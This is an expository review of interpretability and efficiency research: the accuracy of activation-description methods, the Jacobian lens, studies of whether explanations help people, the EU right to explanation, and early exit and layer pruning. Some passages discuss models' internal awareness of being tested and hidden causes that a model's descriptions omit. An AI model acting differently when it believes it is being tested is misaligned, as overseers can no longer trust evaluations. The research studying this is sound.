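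On real text, the more common reason false details survive is that each one has little effect on reconstruction. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and detected an effect on reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, but the result suggests that getting a particular name or number wrong barely reduces the verbalizer's reward.

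False details may still matter collectively. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, about nine in ten of the specific details were false, yet replacing them all with others of the same type lowered the explained variance by 0.22. Rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.07. The two experiments used different models, but their results are compatible, because several wrong names from the right field could together indicate what kind of text the model was reading, even if no single name was needed.

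### What a reader can learn from the descriptions

Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell true statements from false ones. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions with one or two claims changed. A judge model then ranked them. A score of 0 per cent meant the judge did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100 per cent meant a perfect ranking. With the autoencoder's descriptions, the judge scored 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it scored 92 to 100 per cent. In other tests, the descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from than for telling true accounts from false ones.

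Denamganaï also adapted the planted-hint experiment to answers without a chain of thought, to test whether the descriptions reveal something that the transcript doesn't. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. But the descriptions of the same activation never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little information about whether it had caused the answer.

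Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested a wider range of causes. They looked for unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations, edited the prompts and measured what changed. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone.

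The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The predictor could not run the edited prompts or intervene on the activations, because either could have revealed the answer.

### Replies and changes to the training

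Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. On average, true claims about the input text recur more often than false ones, and deleting a true claim worsens reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second effect is too noisy to verify an individual claim. Both results concern only claims about the input text, so it isn't known whether recurring claims about the model's reasoning are equally reliable.

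Larger models may also produce better descriptions. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 93 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B to 83 per cent for Gemma-3-12B and 76 per cent for Gemma-3-27B. But it was also 76 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, so size alone may not solve the problem. Opus 4.6 appears to do better, although its results come from different texts and a different judge.

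A third reply is that researchers can test claims that the text can't settle by planting a behaviour or making a controlled change, because they then know the right answer. When researchers changed Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested, the descriptions mentioned testing more often or less often, as expected. Anthropic also reports signs of awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track some representations that the model doesn't express in its output. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning often leaves unusual content in the activations, which is easy to notice because it has no source in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so success with planted motives may not carry over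 to ordinary behaviour.

Other researchers have tried changing the reward. Lek and colleagues show that the standard reward can overlook useful information. If μ(z) is the average of all the activations that a description z could refer to, the smallest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Learning that it is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the smallest possible error remains 2 and the description gets no credit.

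Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help a reconstructor remove the noise. In the example, "horizontal" now helps because the noisy activation partly indicates whether the original pointed left or right. The table compares the two rewards. Accuracy is the share of questions about the source text that a judge model answered correctly from the description.

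| Model | Standard reward: accuracy | Standard reward: unsupported or contradicted claims | Flow-NLA: accuracy | Flow-NLA: unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 83.7% | 80.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 77.8% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 81.3% | 78.4% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA made the descriptions more truthful without making them less informative, but most claims still lacked support. A more direct approach is to reward the verbalizer for names and numbers that occur in the source text. In one experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, this raised their share from 12 to 42 per cent without harming reconstruction. But this approach rewards facts that a reader could find in the text anyway, and Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the text would make descriptions focus less on what only the activation can reveal.

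Dingeto instead changes the model under study, training it to keep chosen content readable by a simple probe. The probe can then check a description's claims about that content. In a small model, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the training. Developers must choose the content in advance, so the method can't verify a cause that nobody anticipated.

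### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an older and simpler technique, applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. It often works poorly in the middle of a model, where later layers have yet to transform the activation.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, approximates that transformation. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, it averages how small changes in each layer's activation affect a later target layer. This gives one linear map per layer, which takes much less compute to apply than a language model that writes a description. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B described a boot striking a "sphere" while avoiding the word "ball". At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability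 of 0.54, while the logit lens produced only fragments of punctuation with probabilities of about 0.001.

Two later versions are designed to make the average less noisy. The R-lens changes how the software traces effects backwards through the layers. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the J++ lens adds a separate estimate for each cluster of similar activations, then combines the estimates with weights that mostly discard the poor ones. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens recovered intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

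These lenses can't produce a made-up explanation of an activation, as a verbalizer can, but they output only separate words. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the J-lens a welcome improvement on the logit lens that needs little compute, but notes that it identifies what a model represents and reveals little about how the model computed it. A reader who sees "Russian" and "user" in a list, for example, still has to work out how the two are related.

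## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be useless to the person who reads it. Whether it helps depends on what the reader has to do. A loan officer may want to predict which applications the model will reject, or may have to decide whether to accept or overrule a particular rejection. The rejected applicant needs grounds for contesting the decision.

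An explanation can help someone predict a model's outputs, spot its errors or contest its decisions, but an explanation that helps with one of these may not help with another. Someone who knows that a model adds a fixed sum for each bathroom can predict its house valuations and still not notice when one is absurd. A loan applicant who learns that she was refused because the lender had her old address might contest the decision without being able to predict anything else the model does. Researchers have tested in controlled experiments whether explanations help people predict outputs and spot errors, but mostly courts and legislators have considered what a person needs to contest a decision.

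### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a linear formula that used either two or eight facts about an apartment. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were identical in every version for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

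In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. The reported test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact version as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on typical apartments.

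The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom without adjusting for this odd combination, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction by about 0.2 standard deviations less than people who could not. In a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations.

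Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. An operator can produce such a note by comparing the input with past inputs, without knowing how the model works.

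A linear formula is much simpler than a language model, and the participants were not property experts. But the formula was a perfectly faithful explanation, because it was the model itself. Its failure to help people catch mistakes therefore can't be due to an inaccurate account of the model's reasoning.

### How persuasion can leave accuracy unchanged

An explanation may make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them tell whether it is right. Suppose a person sorts 50 beer reviews into positive and negative with advice from a model that is right about 42 of them. The table compares seeing only the model's recommendation with also seeing a persuasive explanation. The acceptance figures are invented.

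| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 42) | 39 | 41 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 8) | 3 | 5 |
| Total accepted | 42 | 46 |
| Correct final decisions (of 50) | 44 | 44 |

The person agrees with the model more often and decides no better. Two extra correct decisions, from accepting good advice, cancel two extra mistakes, from accepting bad advice. If the model is right with probability p and there are only two possible answers,

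change in accuracy = p × rise in acceptance of correct advice − (1 − p) × rise in acceptance of wrong advice

In the example, the model is right 84 per cent of the time (p = 0.84). The explanation raises acceptance of correct advice by 5 percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by 25, and the effects on the person's accuracy roughly cancel out because the model is right much more often than it is wrong. If the explanation persuaded the person to accept all the advice, their accuracy would fall from 88 per cent to the model's 84 per cent.

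The same formula shows why an explanation that only persuades can look helpful in an experiment. When the model is much more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice raises accuracy whether or not the explanation contains any useful information. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in earlier studies. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy alone and 75 per cent with an AI's advice and explanations, but the AI alone scored 87 per cent, so leaving the person out would have given the most accurate results.

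Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their studies had 1,626 participants, with about 100 in each condition of the main experiments. Two tasks involved judging whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and the third used logic questions from the American law school admission test. For the reviews, participants earned a small sum for each correct decision and a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90 per cent. They couldn't earn the bonus by copying the model, which was right 84 per cent of the time.

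On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent working alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. When the interface also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, they scored 88 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adding explanations to the recommendation and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

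For the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 per cent on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on the AI less. The researchers also showed people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to follow the AI blindly in those cases, but their final decisions were not significantly better, perhaps because a person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer.

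Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations helped them. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent called the AI's assistance useful when it came with expert-written explanations adapted to the AI's confidence, compared with 57 per cent when they saw only the confidence score. But the expert's explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate than automatically generated ones did.

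### Evidence from many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

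Human-AI combinations did better than either people alone or the AI alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified images of birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, with the same interface, people scored 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who know a task well are also better at deciding when to trust advice about it. If so, explanations help least where the AI is strongest, because the people reading them are least able to spot what is wrong.

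Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made small checks. The overall pattern is much the same as in the earlier experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI on its own.

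This time explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is the best recent evidence for explanations, but it is weak evidence that they help people recognize errors. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in ways that also affected performance. Also, when the AI performs better than the person, an explanation can produce a gain over working alone just by persuading people to accept the AI's answers. To rule that out, researchers would have to report how often people accepted wrong answers with and without the explanation.

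A language model's explanation often contains an argument for its answer, such as a calculation or a quotation from a document, which a reader can check directly. Checking it could help people catch errors even if the model reached its answer in some other way. This benefit would come from the quality of the argument, and an account of the model's internals might add nothing to it.

Much of the evidence on whether descriptions generated from activations are useful comes from tests in which language models read them, such as the prediction tests by Karvonen, Ong and their colleagues. People might get more out of the descriptions than models do, because they have knowledge a model may lack, or less, because a confident, readable paragraph may persuade them too easily.

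### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most encouraging result for internal features comes from chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human players might not have. They looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, and kept the ones that were hard to express in terms of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

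Four grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles chosen to illustrate these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to further puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44.

In the final test, the players had to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar positions without a recommendation to agree with, so persuasion can't explain these gains. They were experts who already had the knowledge to make sense of the examples.

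But the numbers are very small. The percentages are consistent with three players getting 12 puzzles per stage and the fourth getting 16, which would make the improvements five, three, two and one puzzles. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so practice or easier puzzles in the last stage could account for part of the gain. A useful comparison would be to give other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to strong but otherwise unselected positions. If they improved just as much, the search through the activations would have contributed little. The paper also reports a case in which the teaching failed.

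Researchers don't know how much more knowledge of this kind they could extract. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people could learn, or ideas that people couldn't use in play.

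### What European law requires

A person whom an automated system has turned down needs to know enough to object. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what such a person may demand. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good.

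The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The ruling settled a dispute over whether this right exists, at least for such decisions. The right is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let them tell which of their personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company must provide an explanation even if its system is complex.

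The Court also suggested that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. Such an explanation describes how the system behaves, and a company can test it by changing the data and running the system again.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. "Equal weighting" is short and easy to understand, but it did not explain why the operator treated the woman as a bad risk. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she received, the company has to explain the difference.

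Checking an explanation takes more information than reading one. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about the woman, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that a company that objects that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria could not, as a general rule, deny access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

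Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, people can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The deployer, which is the organization that uses the system, must provide the explanation, not the developer. Unlike the right in the Austrian case, this right also covers decisions in which a human had the final say. It applies to nearly all the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, as the trade body Leaseurope notes.

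It is not entirely clear when people can first use this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Amendments adopted that summer postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the obligations attached to them, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the amendments, lists no change to it, so from its wording it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that nobody can invoke it until the classification rules apply. The right under the data protection regulation doesn't depend on either date.

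### What the methods can supply

A deployer can do much of what the law requires without knowing a model's internals. It should be able to describe the AI system's role from its own procedures, for example by stating whether staff saw the score before or after they read the application. It can rerun the model to find out whether a higher income or a shorter list of debts would have changed the result. With a language model, it would have to do so several times because answers can vary between runs.

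Input scores such as Shapley values provide a short list of the data that counted, which seems close to what the law requires. But the most popular methods don't reliably show whether changing an entry would help, and the Court thought that this information might be sufficient. The methods also often disagree, so a company could pick the ranking that is easiest to defend.

An attribution graph comes closer to describing the procedure the model actually applied. In its raw form, it is also close to the detailed step-by-step account that the Court rejected. The method often fails. When it works, somebody would have to turn the graph into a few sentences for the applicant, and those sentences would need checking too. A lender that rents its model from another company may not have access to the activations needed to build the graph.

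Generated descriptions, by contrast, are concise and easy to read but often inaccurate. A lender that sent one to an applicant would risk repeating what happened in Austria, where the woman received a clear explanation that did not match the decision. A model's written reasoning carries a similar risk when it omits a factor that determined the answer.

Internal methods could add more when the important cause is not an entry on the application form. Suppose a model infers an applicant's ethnic origin from her name and address and lowers her score because of it. European law generally forbids fully automated decisions based on such data. Rerunning the model with a different income would not reveal this, though swapping names across many applications might, if someone thought to test for it. A probe could show that the model represents ethnic origin, and suppressing that representation could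 show whether it affects the score.

The applicant couldn't do any of this herself, and she would have little use for the raw results. They would be more useful to a supervisory authority or a court-appointed expert, who has time to study a graph and repeat an intervention, and can obtain material that the company won't show the applicant. The expert could then check whether the short explanation given to the applicant was true.

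## Skipping layers, heads and neurons

An engineer who wants a faster model may only need to know whether the output would stay the same without a given component, whereas an expert checking an explanation needs to know what the component does. The output might stay the same for several reasons, and each allows a different reduction in computation.

Some components contribute almost nothing on any input, so an engineer can delete them permanently, which saves both memory and time. Others duplicate each other, so the engineer can delete one of a pair but not both. Others matter only on some inputs, such as arithmetic problems. Their weights have to stay in memory, and skipping them saves time only if deciding when to skip them takes little computation. Average effects don't distinguish these cases, because a component that decides the answer to one question in a hundred has a small average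 effect, and so does either of two duplicates.

### Predictions before the last layer

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a blog post, introduced the logit lens, the forerunner of the Jacobian lens. For the vector h after any layer ℓ, the lens computes next-token probabilities as if ℓ were the last layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W × norm(h_ℓ))

Here W is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling applied before it. The method can work because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so vectors at different depths may share roughly the same coordinates.

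In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or words of the right grammatical type. By the middle, the model often had a good guess, which later layers refined. When a text about GPT-3 broke off at "an aut", an intermediate layer favoured "oreceptor" before the model produced the correct "oregressive". If the right token is often in place halfway through, skipping the remaining layers might save time.

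The same post contains a counterexample. A passage says that people sometimes use "plasma" for a state of matter, then starts a parallel sentence about other times when people use the word. GPT-2 correctly repeated "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the last few layers, so stopping early would have produced something else.

The lens also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that different layers may represent the same feature differently. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, corrected for such differences with a linear shortcut. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a model, recorded the vectors at layer ℓ and at the final layer L for one random token per sentence, and fitted the matrix A that minimizes

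Σ ‖A h_ℓ − h_L‖²

The product A h_ℓ then replaces the final vector. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token predicted from this product matched the full model's in 28 to 45 per cent of cases even in early layers. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than with the plain logit lens. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) uses two narrow matrices in place of A, which together contain a fiftieth as many numbers.

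### When to stop

Early exit means producing a token from an intermediate layer and skipping the rest. (Ending a chain of thought early is different, because it saves whole tokens.) The idea is older than the logit lens, since engineers had already used it for image classifiers. What it needs is a rule for deciding when an intermediate prediction is good enough. Yom Din and colleagues used one from earlier work, which stops at token i if

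p₁ − p₂ > 0.9λ + 0.1 × e^(−4i/N)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, N is the typical length of the text and λ sets how cautious the rule is. With λ = 0.8, the required gap is 0.82 at the start of a text and falls to about 0.72 by the end. The extra caution at the start makes sense because an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

In a 24-layer GPT-2, the researchers adjusted λ until the chosen token matched the full model's 95 per cent of the time. The linear shortcut then saved 3.3 layers per token on average, compared with 1.4 for the plain lens.

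Yom Din and colleagues counted layers rather than time, which leaves out the computation needed to check the prediction. In this model the output matrix has about 51 million weights and a layer about 13 million, so one additional check takes about as much arithmetic as four layers, which is more than the rule saved. A check adds proportionally less computation in larger models, whose layers are bigger relative to their vocabulary, and a system can also check at only a few layers.

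Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) point out in *Beyond Greedy Exits* that early layers can also be very confident in a wrong answer, and that a confidence threshold tuned on one set of data may not suit another. Their method estimates how reliable the confidence is and adjusts the threshold during use. They report speed-ups of 1.7 to 2.1 times with less than a 2 per cent loss in performance on tasks including classification, image captioning and summarization.

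*Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the overconfidence. A classifier's scores depend on an activation x only along certain directions, and the remaining part, x⊥, has no effect on them however large it is. The method treats a high value of ‖x⊥‖ ÷ ‖x‖ as a sign of uncertainty and combines it with the usual scores. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, this gave an average speed-up of 2.19 times with negligible loss. But the models tested were classifiers, which make one decision per text, whereas a model that generates text has to continue after each exit.

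### How much time a skipped layer saves

Suppose a model has 80 layers and can stop at layer 60 for 40 per cent of its tokens. The share of layer computation it saves is

0.4 × (80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 10 per cent

Even if time fell in proportion, the model would be only 1.11 times as fast.

Batching reduces the gain further, because the chip can skip fetching the weights of layers 61 to 80 only if every request in the batch stops at layer 60 on the same step. If exits are independent, all four requests in a batch of four stop there on 2.6 per cent of steps, which cuts the fetching of layer weights by 0.6 per cent. With a batch of sixteen, this happens about once in two million steps.

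Skipping layers also leaves gaps in the key-value cache. A token that stops at layer 60 has no keys or values for layers 61 to 80, but later tokens that go deeper need to attend to it there. One remedy is to copy the token's layer-60 vector to the skipped layers and compute the missing keys and values from it. This adds back some of the skipped arithmetic, and the results are only approximate. Another is to run the missing layers later, alongside the next token that needs them. This lets several tokens share one fetch of the weights, but it only postpones the arithmetic.

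In *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, Bae (2025) develops the second remedy and warns that letting each token exit separately can make batched generation slower overall. Bae also proposes models that apply the same layers repeatedly, so that tokens at different depths can share a fetch. Bae calls the resulting speed-ups "hypothetical" because they combine measured times per token with simulated generation and count only time spent in the transformer blocks.

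### Heads and neurons

Permanent removal avoids these difficulties because the component is gone for every request. In 2019 Voita and colleagues attached a gate to each attention head in a trained translation model and continued training with a penalty on open gates. On an English–Russian task, removing 38 of the 48 heads in the part of the model that processes the source text lowered translation quality by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The heads that remained longest tended to have recognizable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation. This is some of the better evidence that a component's function can predict whether a model needs it, though the model was small by current standards and performed only one task.

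*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to recent models. A head's attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something, and many heads attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Removing these heads left accuracy close to its original level, while removing other heads had more variable effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. In deeper layers, strong attention to the start marker was a reliable sign that a head could be removed, but its meaning in the first layers depended on the architecture.

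For neurons, the case for skipping can be exact. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons,

output = Σ sⱼvⱼ

where sⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. If sⱼ is zero, leaving the neuron out changes nothing. Voita and colleagues reported in 2024 that in some layers of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion weights, more than 70 per cent of neurons were never active on a large and varied collection of text. An engineer could delete those neurons, although they might matter for some kind of text that the collection lacked.

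Many more neurons are inactive on a particular token but active on others. Deja Vu, a 2023 system by Liu and colleagues, uses small predictors to guess which heads and neurons the next computation will need, and skips the rest. It ran OPT-175B more than twice as fast as a well-optimized alternative, with no reported loss of quality.

Both results depend on a property of the OPT models, whose activation function sets every negative value to exactly zero. Many newer models use gated functions such as SwiGLU, as Zhang and colleagues note, and these rarely produce an exact zero, so skipping a neuron in such a model is an approximation. Batching also reduces the savings. If each request needs an independently chosen tenth of the neurons, a batch of sixteen needs about 81 per cent of them.

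### Removing whole layers

Deleting a layer saves arithmetic, weights and cache at once, and needs no special hardware. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, choose which layers to delete with a score called Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average of (h_in · h_out) ÷ (‖h_in‖ × ‖h_out‖)

A layer's score is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving it, averaged over tokens. A layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores close to zero. The researchers run the model on sample texts from a collection of books, rank the layers by score and delete the lowest-scoring ones, without further training.

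The table shows their results for a quantized version of Llama 2 7B. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.0 | 43.2% | 1.00× |
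| 28 | 10.2 | 41.6% | 1.08× |
| 24 | 22.3 | 41.7% | 1.16× |
| 23 | 40.8 | 43.4% | 1.19× |

With nine layers removed, the model answered exam questions as well as before, but its perplexity was five times as high. The speed-up was also smaller than the 1.39 times that would have resulted if running time had fallen in proportion to the number of layers.

When the researchers removed the same share of layers from the unquantized model, its score for summarizing news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points. The 13-billion-weight version's summarization score fell less, from 23.5 to 17.6, when they removed about a quarter of its layers. Men and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suspected that small errors accumulate as a model generates text.

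Also in 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed consecutive blocks of deep layers, chosen by a similar measure, and repaired the models with a little fine-tuning. They could remove up to half the layers before scores on question-answering benchmarks fell sharply. Together, these results gave layer removal a reputation for barely hurting performance.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

In a multiple-choice test, the tester usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to a few fixed answers, so the model only has to rank the right answer highest and doesn't have to write anything. More recent work has tested shortened models on tasks that require hundreds or thousands of correct tokens in a row.

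*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer reasoning model, and tested it on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. With up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, the model solved 45 per cent of the problems with one layer removed and 15 per cent with two. These figures are averages over three removal methods, one of which merges layers instead of deleting them. MMLU scores declined only gradually over the same range.

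The shortened models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B. The share of its answers that repeated a long string of text at least ten times rose from 10 per cent to 40 per cent with one layer removed, and to 100 per cent with two. This can reduce speed as well as accuracy, because a model that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit takes longer to finish, even if it generates each token slightly faster.

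Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the verbatim repetition but did not restore the original performance, and the gap grew when the models had more tokens to reason with. Not every result fits this account. With two late layers removed and a lighter form of fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B answered 17 of 30 problems correctly at the best of five learning rates. But it answered between 6 and 14 correctly at the other four, and the researchers chose the best rate by its score on those same problems.

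In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained each shortened model on the original's answers to see how much performance it could recover. Llama 3.1 8B recovered to about 90 per cent of its original score on classification tasks but only 63 per cent on tasks that involved writing summaries, code or solutions to mathematics problems.

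They then tried an easier goal. They retrained all the weights of the shortened models on school mathematics problems and tested the models on similar problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 for the original model. Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 2.1 to 65.2 per cent, compared with 89.4 for the original.

Accumulated errors explain only part of the loss. Even when the answer was a single digit, as in "(7 + 5) − 6", removing the layers cut Qwen's accuracy from 96 to 37 per cent, and retraining raised it only to 74 per cent. The shortened models were also worse at closing brackets in computer code. In a sample of 100 wrong answers to the school problems from the original Qwen, 14 were pure calculation errors, compared with 23 in a sample from the shortened and retrained model. Logic errors were about equally common in both.

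Much longer retraining might repair this damage, though Shrestha and colleagues found that Minitron, a public model from NVIDIA, still had serious trouble with simple arithmetic. NVIDIA made it by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and retraining on about 94 billion tokens. NVIDIA reported stronger results after later training stages, which the public version did not go through. Few users of open models could afford even the first stage.

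Removing a quarter of the layers made the models about 1.3 times as fast. Removing only two layers made them 1.10 to 1.15 times as fast and kept 85 to 90 per cent of their performance. That could be a good trade-off for sorting documents, but it is a poor one for a reasoning model, which may lose a tenth of its ability while becoming only a tenth faster.

### Whether a similarity score counts as understanding

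Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher Block Influence scores tended to reduce performance more, and that using the score to choose which layers to delete worked better than several alternatives, such as removing the deepest layers first. But the score can be low for reasons unrelated to what a layer has learned.

In most current models, a rescaling step before each block keeps the block's output at roughly the same size at every depth. The residual stream keeps growing as the outputs add up, so each addition turns it less. Men and colleagues derive this effect for networks with random weights. In a simplified version, every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, which after L layers has length √L. The next layer's score is then

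BI = 1 − √(L ÷ (L + 1))

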